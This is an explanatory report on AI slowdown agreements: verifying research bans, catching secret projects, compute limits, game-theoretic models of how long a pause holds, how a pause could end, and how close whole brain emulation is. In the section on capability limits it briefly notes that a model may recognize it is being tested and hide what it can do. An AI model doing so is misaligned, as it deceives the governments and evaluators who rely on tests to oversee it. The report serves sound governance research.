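New training methods may make even large runs harder to detect. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which uses several data centers, from decentralized training, in which community members contribute their own hardware. Either could also make a run harder to shut down. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could use such methods to get around limits on the size of a single cluster, and that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections are the best responses. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studied is still far smaller than frontier runs.

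Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, goes further and argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing," so controlling it would mean controlling the world's computing infrastructure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest skeptical position and accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. For now, though, frontier developers depend on specialized chips from a handful of factories, and inspectors could watch those factories without controlling every computer.

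### Checking people and code

Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments could verify a ban on the research itself. It considers verification under the draft treaty and leaves open which research the ban would cover. It assumes, for its checks on chips, that governments have already found the vast majority of them. The violators could be a secret government project, an established AI company or a few rogue researchers. Of the paper's 28 measures, eight would help to find or deter secret projects, and twelve would apply to organizations that had declared themselves. Five would check how declared chips were used, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

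Few people can do frontier research, which makes them easier to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could track where these people work and interview them. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as an international center founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

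Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher in an authoritarian country would also need protection, so the draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

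The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by letting inspectors question a facility's staff. But it is hard to tell who is lying. Scher suggests research into better lie detection but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 researchers are breaking a ban, and that a test catches 80 percent of liars but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. The test would flag 16 violators and 998 innocent researchers. Inspectors could use such a test only to decide whom to investigate further.

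Inspectors could learn more at companies that had declared themselves. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Auditors could work on site, much as embedded evaluators do now. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. If these measures were not enough, researchers might have to work in secure offices without personal devices.

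These measures would affect even AI researchers who never broke a rule. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. American courts might also object on free speech grounds. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. The question nearly reached the Court in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

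Most people would obey a ban without any of this. Scher guesses that the threat of punishment would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If 5,000 people do such research today, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 researchers.

### Could inspectors catch a team of twenty?

Imagine that twenty former employees of an AI company continue banned research with 64 H100s. The chips would have cost about $2 million in 2025 and would draw about 64 kilowatts. Keeping that many together outside a monitored site would already break the draft treaty, which allows the equivalent of 16. The team could be caught at several points:

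| What the team does | What could expose it | Why it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains chips | Sales records, chip tracking, undercover sellers | Many existing chips have no known owner |
| Sets up a site | A tip followed by a search | Satellites and electricity records cannot single it out |
| Keeps twenty people at work | Whistleblowers, interviews, employment checks | Members may be loyal or good at lying |
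| Tests ideas | Checks on any chips it rents | Nobody monitors its own chips |
| Builds a frontier model | Review of training code at large data centers | A government could provide a secret site |

The checks on people offer the best chance of catching the team early. If each member has an independent probability *q* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* members does so within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). If *q* is 2 percent, a team of twenty has a 33 percent chance of exposure in one year and a 70 percent chance in three. The odds would be lower if the team chose its members for loyalty and higher if the reward for reporting were large.

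AI agents would reduce the number of people who could expose a secret project. In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. At that rate, five people with agents could do as much as twenty without them, and the chance of exposure over three years would fall from 70 to 26 percent. The group would need capable models on its own chips, because inspectors could monitor rented models. That is why Scher wants governments to keep AI systems that can do AI research from spreading or, preferably, to prevent their development. It may already be too late to prevent it.

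If nobody talks, the team is most likely to be caught when it tries to use its results. Its 64 chips could complete a training run at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations in about six months. A frontier model would take far longer, so the team would need a large data center, where inspectors could review the training code for undeclared methods. This review could stop the team from using a discovery at scale, but the discovery would still exist and might leak.

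A team working for its government would be harder to catch. The police would not look for it, and it could move from its small site to a secret data center. Other governments could ask for a surprise inspection, but the draft treaty requires the executive council to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China would both sit on that council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse surprise inspections, yet no member has ever requested one.

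### Can an inspector recognize a forbidden paradigm?

Suppose a government banned training large neural networks by trial and error but allowed systems that only predict, such as LawZero's Scientist AI. Both kinds of developer could use the same chips and much of the same software. Power readings would help little, since they do not even reliably distinguish training from other work. An inspector would have to read the code to see what the training rewarded, then confirm that the operator had run that code.

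Inspectors might be able to enforce a rule about a specific technique, but a rule about what research will lead to is much harder to apply. The draft treaty restricts work that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence and permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. But a method that lets a drug-discovery network learn from less data might do the same for a general-purpose model. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Inspectors who interpreted the rule broadly would stop useful medical research, but a narrow interpretation could let developers present general research as medical.

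President Bush's stem cell policy avoided this problem because scientists only had to show that a cell line already existed in August 2001. The closest equivalent for AI is a list of approved training methods, which the draft treaty would apply to medium-sized training runs. An inspector could compare the code with the list without having to guess where the research might lead.

Such a list would also hold back safer paradigms, because their methods are new too. LawZero would need permission to use the techniques that make its system different. Anyone who wanted to redirect research rather than stop it would have to approve safer methods quickly, and every developer would have a reason to call its own method safe.

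A ban on today's dominant approach to AI would be easier to check than a ban on a possible successor, because large neural networks need many specialized chips and a successor might not. Scher and colleagues would let governments extend the restrictions to other fields that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. They admit that a few researchers might be able to develop a new approach on ordinary hardware. Tracking AI chips would not reveal such a group, so governments would have to rely on informants, interviews and spies.

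### Restricting compute or capabilities instead

A limit on compute avoids the question of what counts as forbidden research. Inspectors would check how many operations a training run used, not what its designers hoped to learn. Scientists could publish freely, and governments would have no reason to question thousands of them. The largest runs need equipment that is hard to hide, so a limit on them is also the rule inspectors could enforce best today.

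Its weakness, like that of the draft treaty's limits, is algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s to train today, which satellites could probably find. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it drops to 100 H100s, few enough to fit in a container, after

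*t* = ln(10,000/100) / ln *r* years

That is 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and a little over 13 months if *r* is 60. The legal limit would have to fall just as fast, until it covered computers that ordinary people own.

A limit on compute might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many of the best methods show their benefit only at large scale. If so, researchers without large clusters would miss some of them. Barnett nevertheless concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two findings are compatible, since small experiments could produce half of the improvements but much less than half of the total gain. Even at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, such limits would remain effective for only a few years.

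Governments could instead limit what AI systems are able to do and leave the methods to developers. They would then need to know that the model they tested was the one the company used. Scher and Thiergart wrote that secure hardware could nearly guarantee this in theory, though existing chips might not withstand an attack by a determined government. The tests are less dependable, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Governments also cannot test a model they don't know exists.

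Tests would be more useful for checking declared companies. If a company's new model was much better than its permitted compute and methods could explain, inspectors would have a reason to search its code and interview its staff.

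## How long could a slowdown last, and how would it end?

Limits that inspectors can enforce in the first year of an agreement may be unenforceable a few years later, because companies keep installing chips and better algorithms let each chip do more. A party that breaks the agreement later therefore gains more, and faster.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, estimates in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) how quickly algorithms alone could undo a pause. He relies on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer who ignored the pause, with a fraction *f* of the leader's compute, would match the paused leader after

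*t* = 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months

At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need 53. Ho and colleagues' range was 5 to 14 months per halving, so the developer with a tenth might need anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Progress could slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on capabilities, with less compute for experiments. It could also speed up if AI systems did the work.

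Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years. He thinks secret work on algorithms may rule out a pause of several decades.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is unused capacity that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump when it ends. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides equations that show how large the jump could be. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Without a pause, AI systems in his scenario take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If companies pause for *d* months at the start of that period, keep installing chips and then restart at full speed, the remaining work takes

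*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × 2^(−*d*/12)) months

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Time from restart to the end | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 4× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64× | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

The overhang cancels more than half of a one-year pause. After a three-year pause, the whole transition takes less than four months, leaving researchers little time to find a dangerous ability in one model before the next appears. Carlsmith also worries about the effect on a society that has not adapted to the accumulated progress.

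However, companies might not accumulate chips this fast, because they would have less reason to buy them if they could not train new models. Serving customers would still justify many purchases. Overhang can also exist without a pause. In 2023, training runs cost a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies could have spent, so a big jump was already possible. Companies now spend much closer to their limits, which leaves less room for such a jump.

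In Gan's simulations, a pause by both countries greatly reduces the risk despite the overhang. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both race, 27 percent after a 12-month pause spent on safety research, and 2.3 percent after a 36-month one. But he assumes that a given gain in capability adds the same risk whether it takes a year or a week, so his results don't address the concern that sudden gains are more dangerous than gradual ones.

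The results also assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for example by intervening against its program. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

### Gan's agreement clock

Gan built his model to find out how long two rivals would keep an agreement to pause. One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods:

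follower's monthly progress = own research + *δ* × gap

Suppose the leader stops when it is 10 points ahead, and that each month the follower gains 0.34 points from its own research and 13 percent of the remaining gap from diffusion. At first the follower gains 1.64 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months if it continued. But as the gap shrinks there is less left to copy, so catching up takes about twelve months.

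A country with a six-month lead could therefore stop alone for up to a year, twice as long as Amodei's rule suggests. Gan took the twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and used it to infer how much diffusion matters. This is an assumption about the follower that nobody has measured.

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same but the follower's stock of chips grows, so the later a secret program began, the less time it would need to catch up. It would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months if it began two years in. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the program and restart its own.

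Gan gives each government the following payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The 2.5 is a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe times 3 units (one for survival and two for half the control over AI), minus a cost of 0.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, as in Grace's first game.

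Monitoring changes this by making it likelier that a cheat loses its advantage. If inspectors would expose a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, they have a 1 − e^(−*mw*) chance of doing so within a window of *w* months. A country that they catch in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and the race resumes. One that escapes gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches

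(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent

which requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if

*w* ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The response window shrinks to 6.89 months by month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to either government.

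The date moves a long way when Gan changes his assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control after a race, not half | 10.8 |
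| The leader's secret program also speeds up, and wins after 12 months' worth of normal progress | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never holds |
| The agreement makes the follower match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The full-speed transition takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. That figure also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. Yet in his scenario, the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first, even though a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes it during the pause.

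The result is even less stable when he replaces the invented chances of catastrophe with those from his simulations. A severe danger gives countries a reason to agree, but it also weakens the threat that enforces the agreement. If a race carries an 80 percent risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Cooperation then holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly and before monitoring becomes too expensive.

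Deterrence in the model is also limited, because a government that cheated despite the 32 percent chance of being detected in time would succeed about two times in three. Governments that feared catastrophe would probably want a higher chance of detection and have to pay for more monitoring to get it.

In Gan's argument, the response window shortens because chips accumulate. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove that cause. Secret progress in algorithms could still shorten the window, but more slowly than algorithms and chips together.

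### Who decides that it is over?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the main nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement. None of these treaties named a goal that would end the agreement once countries reached it. Most dealt instead with a country that wanted to leave early.

An AI agreement could expire on a fixed date. The date would be easy to verify, but reaching it would be little evidence that AI had become safe. Developers who expected the limits to end could also spend the last months preparing to race. The agreement could instead end after a period without serious AI accidents, but safe behavior by today's models is poor evidence about more powerful ones. Somebody who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

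Finke considers progress in preparedness the most accurate condition for ending a slowdown. This could mean progress in safety research, defenses against misuse, and government plans for mass unemployment. It is hard to write a test that developers cannot pass without being safe. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

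Governments might refuse to let a council of experts decide whether the world was ready for the limits to end. Finke therefore recommends that a new organization spend five years proposing conditions for ending them, subject to the member countries' approval. If the countries could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could also leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider obtaining enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took that long.

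This plan protects countries from conditions they dislike, but a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and wait. Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so the members would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips.

Finke would raise the cap on training compute in steps to avoid a race at the end of a pause. Suppose a pause ends with 64 times as much compute available as when it began, and the cap then rises fourfold every six months. The cap would reach the available compute after 18 months if companies added no more chips, or after three years if compute kept doubling every six months. Inspectors would have to keep working throughout, and someone would have to approve each increase.

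Carlsmith favors requiring approval at every stage of development over a single pause followed by unrestricted development. Within one country, a regulator could examine each company's evidence of safety without passing its secrets to competitors. An international body would find this much harder. If it employed Chinese experts, American officials would assume that anything those experts learned about American algorithms would reach Beijing, where a secret project might use it. The countries could share their methods openly, but then the leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might one day check the evidence without revealing the secrets, though he knows of no ready solution.

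### When a partial slowdown backfires

Some people who would welcome slower AI think a partial slowdown could be worse than none. Voluntary restraint holds back the most careful developers and lets the others catch up. More companies would then be near the frontier, with less time to spare for safety. If the restraint collapsed, they would race with all the chips they had accumulated.

Gan's simulations support part of this argument. In these cases the leader restrains itself while the follower races:

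| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

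The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period. Considered alone, it reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent. But most of the delay comes late in the transition, when models are already very capable, so the follower draws close at the most dangerous time. A pause at the start avoids this. If finishing first does not end the danger from the other country, the rule no longer backfires, but acting alone also loses most of its benefit.

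A slowdown that ends early can still help if developers use the time well. Even a 12-month pause by both countries reduces the risk from 80 to 27 percent if the first to finish can end the danger. A national law would restrain careless companies along with careful ones, which removes much of the objection about domestic competitors but not about foreign ones. Carlsmith thinks such laws are more likely to work than international agreements, and that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

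### The price of waiting

Restraint also delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 argument by Bostrom that, for people alive today, even a perfectly managed slowdown should last a few years at most. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Someone who accepts this reasoning should keep waiting only while

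yearly fall in the risk from AI > yearly risk that safe AI would remove

With Carlsmith's figures, the right-hand side is 0.75 percentage points for an individual. For civilization it is about 0.1 points, his rough estimate of the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He thinks the benefit of safety research could easily exceed both figures for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom puts an individual's yearly risk of death at 2.5 percent, which Carlsmith considers too high.

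Governments could therefore agree about every fact and still want to restart AI research at different times. A government that cared mainly about its present citizens would restart sooner than one that gave great weight to future generations. Carlsmith criticizes advocates who demand near-certainty before any restart, because other risks continue in the meantime.

He worries more about two other objections. A system strong enough to restrain every country might concentrate dangerous power, especially if a single international project or one dominant military enforced the rules. Restraint could also let authoritarian governments overtake democracies. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, but developers would then know when to prepare for a race.

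He is less convinced by the claim that serious restraint is politically impossible. The Allies in the Second World War mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money, and he thinks a visible threat from AI could change what governments are willing to do. Some opponents admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive, and he replies that their plan in that case is to die.

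### What the time is for

Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that the models were too weak to learn much from. That is convincing about experiments on the models themselves, but other preparations did not depend on capable AI. An earlier start on secure monitors for chips, for example, would have been useful.

His critics mostly accept that time is more valuable now and say he is asking for too little of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

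Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would buy. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that the rule applies throughout the transition:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

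He expects Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues. Even the longest of these delays is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

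Amodei and Lifland could both be right about how much extra time would help. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of every later model by about 64 percent. If we start from his 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and ignore any risk during the delay, one extra year would reduce the chance to 39 percent and two years to 16 percent. That is a large reduction, as Amodei expects, but getting below 1 percent would take five years, or longer if researchers solved the easiest problems first and made less progress in later years.

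Carlsmith mainly hopes that AI systems can do much of the safety research, because human researchers are few and slow. Others would rather use the time a slowdown provides to enhance human intelligence or emulate human brains. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks restraint is likely to last.

Using AI would speed up safety research, but governments would have to leave powerful models and large amounts of compute in use during the slowdown. A country that abandoned the slowdown could immediately use the same models and chips for capability research.

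## How close is whole brain emulation?

A slowdown in AI research would give people time to emulate human brains only if they could do it before the slowdown ended. An emulation must be detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would. Nobody has yet emulated even a worm to that standard, although researchers have mapped the connections in a fly's brain and run crude models with as many neurons as a human brain.

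Many impressive brain models are simulations rather than emulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that only matches the original's outputs, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

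### From living brain to wiring map

To emulate a brain, researchers would first record the activity of its neurons in the living animal, because mapping the brain destroys it. They would then preserve the brain, image it and trace its connectome, the map of its neurons and the connections between them. Finally, they would build a model from the recordings and the connectome, run it in a real or simulated body, and compare it with the original.

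| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 300 | About 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Connections mapped | About ten animals | A female brain; a male brain and nerve cord | One cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | One cubic millimeter, about a millionth of the brain |
| Neurons recorded at once | About half | Tens of thousands | About a million | Tiny areas, in patients |
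| Largest or most detailed model | 136 neurons in a simulated body | Whole brain, simplified neurons | Cortex only, 9 million neurons | 86 billion simplified neurons, guessed wiring |

Chemical fixation preserves tissue well enough for researchers to map a whole worm or fly brain and small pieces of mouse and human cortex. Larger brains also need better staining, because an electron microscope cannot distinguish cells that are poorly stained. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the abstract of a grant to map part of a mouse brain, lists whole-brain staining among the advances needed to map the entire mouse brain.

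Technicians cut preserved brain tissue into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The images show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with an absorbent polymer like the one in diapers until a light microscope can resolve the same detail. Technicians can also use fluorescent labels to show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopy mostly can't do.

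Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Proofreading the first complete map of an adult fly brain took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). In September 2026, a team from Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and other institutions published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026).

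Brain mapping is much less advanced in mammals. The mapped cubic millimeter of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but researchers have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Recording a living brain is harder still. Electrodes can time signals to the millisecond but usually reach a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, can cover a million neurons in a mouse but is too slow to catch every signal. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) calculates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best optical methods sample about a million neurons 20 times a second, so they fall short by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human.

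### Why the wiring is not enough

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. The simplest way to turn it into a working model is to assume that nothing else differs between neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the fly in 2024. In simplified form, the voltage *V* of each neuron in their model follows the rule

rate of change of *V* = (resting voltage − *V*)/*τ* + *W* × (excitatory synapses − inhibitory synapses)

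where the last term counts only synapses from neurons that have just fired. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires too. Without input, *V* drifts back to its resting value at a speed set by *τ*. If a neuron receives signals through ten excitatory synapses and four inhibitory ones, its input is 6*W*. Mineault explains that all the neurons had the same threshold and timing, and that Shiu's team found the single value of *W* by trial and error.

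When the team activated the virtual fly's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and the firing rates roughly matched recordings from real flies. A fly's wiring therefore determines a surprising amount of its simple behavior. But the model could not learn, and the team kept most of the virtual brain silent during the feeding test so that it would not interfere with the response.

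Synapses vary in strength and delay, and neurons vary in how easily they fire. A wiring map contains little of this information. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), researchers kept the fly's connections fixed but trained the strength of each one separately, and taught the network to add numbers such as 38 and 45. Flies don't do arithmetic, so the same wiring can support very different behavior depending on the strengths.

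The worm *C. elegans* is the best-known example of why a wiring map may not be enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work, yet 40 years later nobody has emulated its 300 or so neurons. Part of the reason is that the worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, signaling molecules that can act outside synapses. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated individual worm neurons and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the anatomy, because neurons were also communicating outside their synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes neuropeptides.

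As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age and sex. If researchers take the wiring from one worm and the activity from others, as they usually must, the model may not match any actual worm.

The most complete worm model, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm crawling toward a chemical. Its developers checked five of the neurons against direct electrical measurements, then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from real worms. These comparisons are a more demanding test than watching the model crawl, but the model covers less than half the nervous system and one kind of behavior.

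Simeon and colleagues skipped the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The networks could predict about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Each doubling of the data divided the prediction error by 1.57. If the length of a good prediction grows as the error shrinks, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require the error to fall ninefold:

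2^(ln 9 / ln 1.57) ≈ 29 times as much data

That is more than 8,000 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the networks learn patterns of activity but not their causes.

Schons thinks critics give too much weight to the worm. It twists as it crawls, and its head can swing nearly twice its width in a second, which makes its neurons harder to follow than those of some larger animals. Zebrafish larvae are transparent and can survive being held still. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same brain, and Schons expected its connectome to be ready in 2026. Zebrafish may well overtake the worm because their neurons are easier to record. But larger animals have neuropeptides too, so better recordings of electrical activity will not solve the problem of chemical signals.

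Learning may be the hardest thing to add to an emulation. A connectome records the brain's wiring at one moment, but a living brain strengthens, weakens and replaces synapses with experience. Because mapping kills the animal, researchers cannot map the same brain before and after it learns something. They have to infer how synapses change from other experiments, and without those rules an emulation could not form new memories.

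### What the virtual flies of 2026 can do

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly and said it had "uploaded" a fly brain. The fly walked toward food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the virtual body activated sensory neurons in the brain model, and a handful of the model's output neurons made the body turn, speed up, groom or feed. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.

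Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determined how the legs moved. Eon's engineers decided by hand how strongly each output neuron in the brain model should affect those controllers. The model's visual system barely influenced the behavior shown, and learning and hormones were largely missing. Eon described what its fly did but gave no numerical comparison with living flies.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a virtual fly to a worm connectome to show why a lifelike video is weak evidence of brain emulation. They sent signals from the fly's body into the connectome at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly wired brain would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place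 in the artificial network.

Srinivas Turaga of Janelia made a similar criticism of Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly." His 2024 brain model is less open to this objection because it had no trained network to produce its results, and his team compared its activity with that of real neurons.

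A convincing test would have to cover what happens inside the brain as well as the behavior. Researchers could silence the same neuron in a model and in a living fly, and see whether both changed the same way. They could then scramble the model's wiring to check whether the real connectome did better than a random one.

The male fly map prompted another wave of demonstrations in September. Two days after its publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most of them did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a demonstration that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned one track and could not play others.

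The most ambitious recent mouse model, from November 2025, simulates the whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 86 connected regions and 26 billion synapses (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using it to study how seizures spread. Nobody has mapped an entire mouse cortex, so the model's wiring represents a typical cortex rather than a particular mouse's. The model also leaves out most of a mouse's neurons, which lie outside the cortex.

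### The scale-up from fly to human

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image one mouse brain. Schons reports that people take 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and 40 hours or more to proofread a mouse neuron, and that PATHFINDER, a new Google tool, reduces this work about 80-fold.

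The table applies these figures to all three brains, using volumes of 0.08, 500 and 1,200,000 cubic millimeters, images with a resolution of 10 nanometers and two bytes per point, and 2,000 working hours a year. It also assumes that a human neuron takes no longer to proofread than a mouse neuron, which is probably optimistic.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image data | 160 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes) |
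| Imaging with one electron microscope | 6 days | 100 years | 240,000 years |
| Proofreading by hand | 29 person-years | 1.4 million person-years | 1.7 billion person-years |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | 4 months of one person's work | 17,500 person-years | 21 million person-years |
| Chips to run a simple model | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |

The figure of 29 person-years for the fly is close to the 33 that the first map took. For the mouse, even an 80-fold saving leaves far too much work, so a complete map requires almost entirely automatic proofreading. Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. At Schons's more recent figure of about $1,000 per neuron, the proofreading would cost $70 billion.

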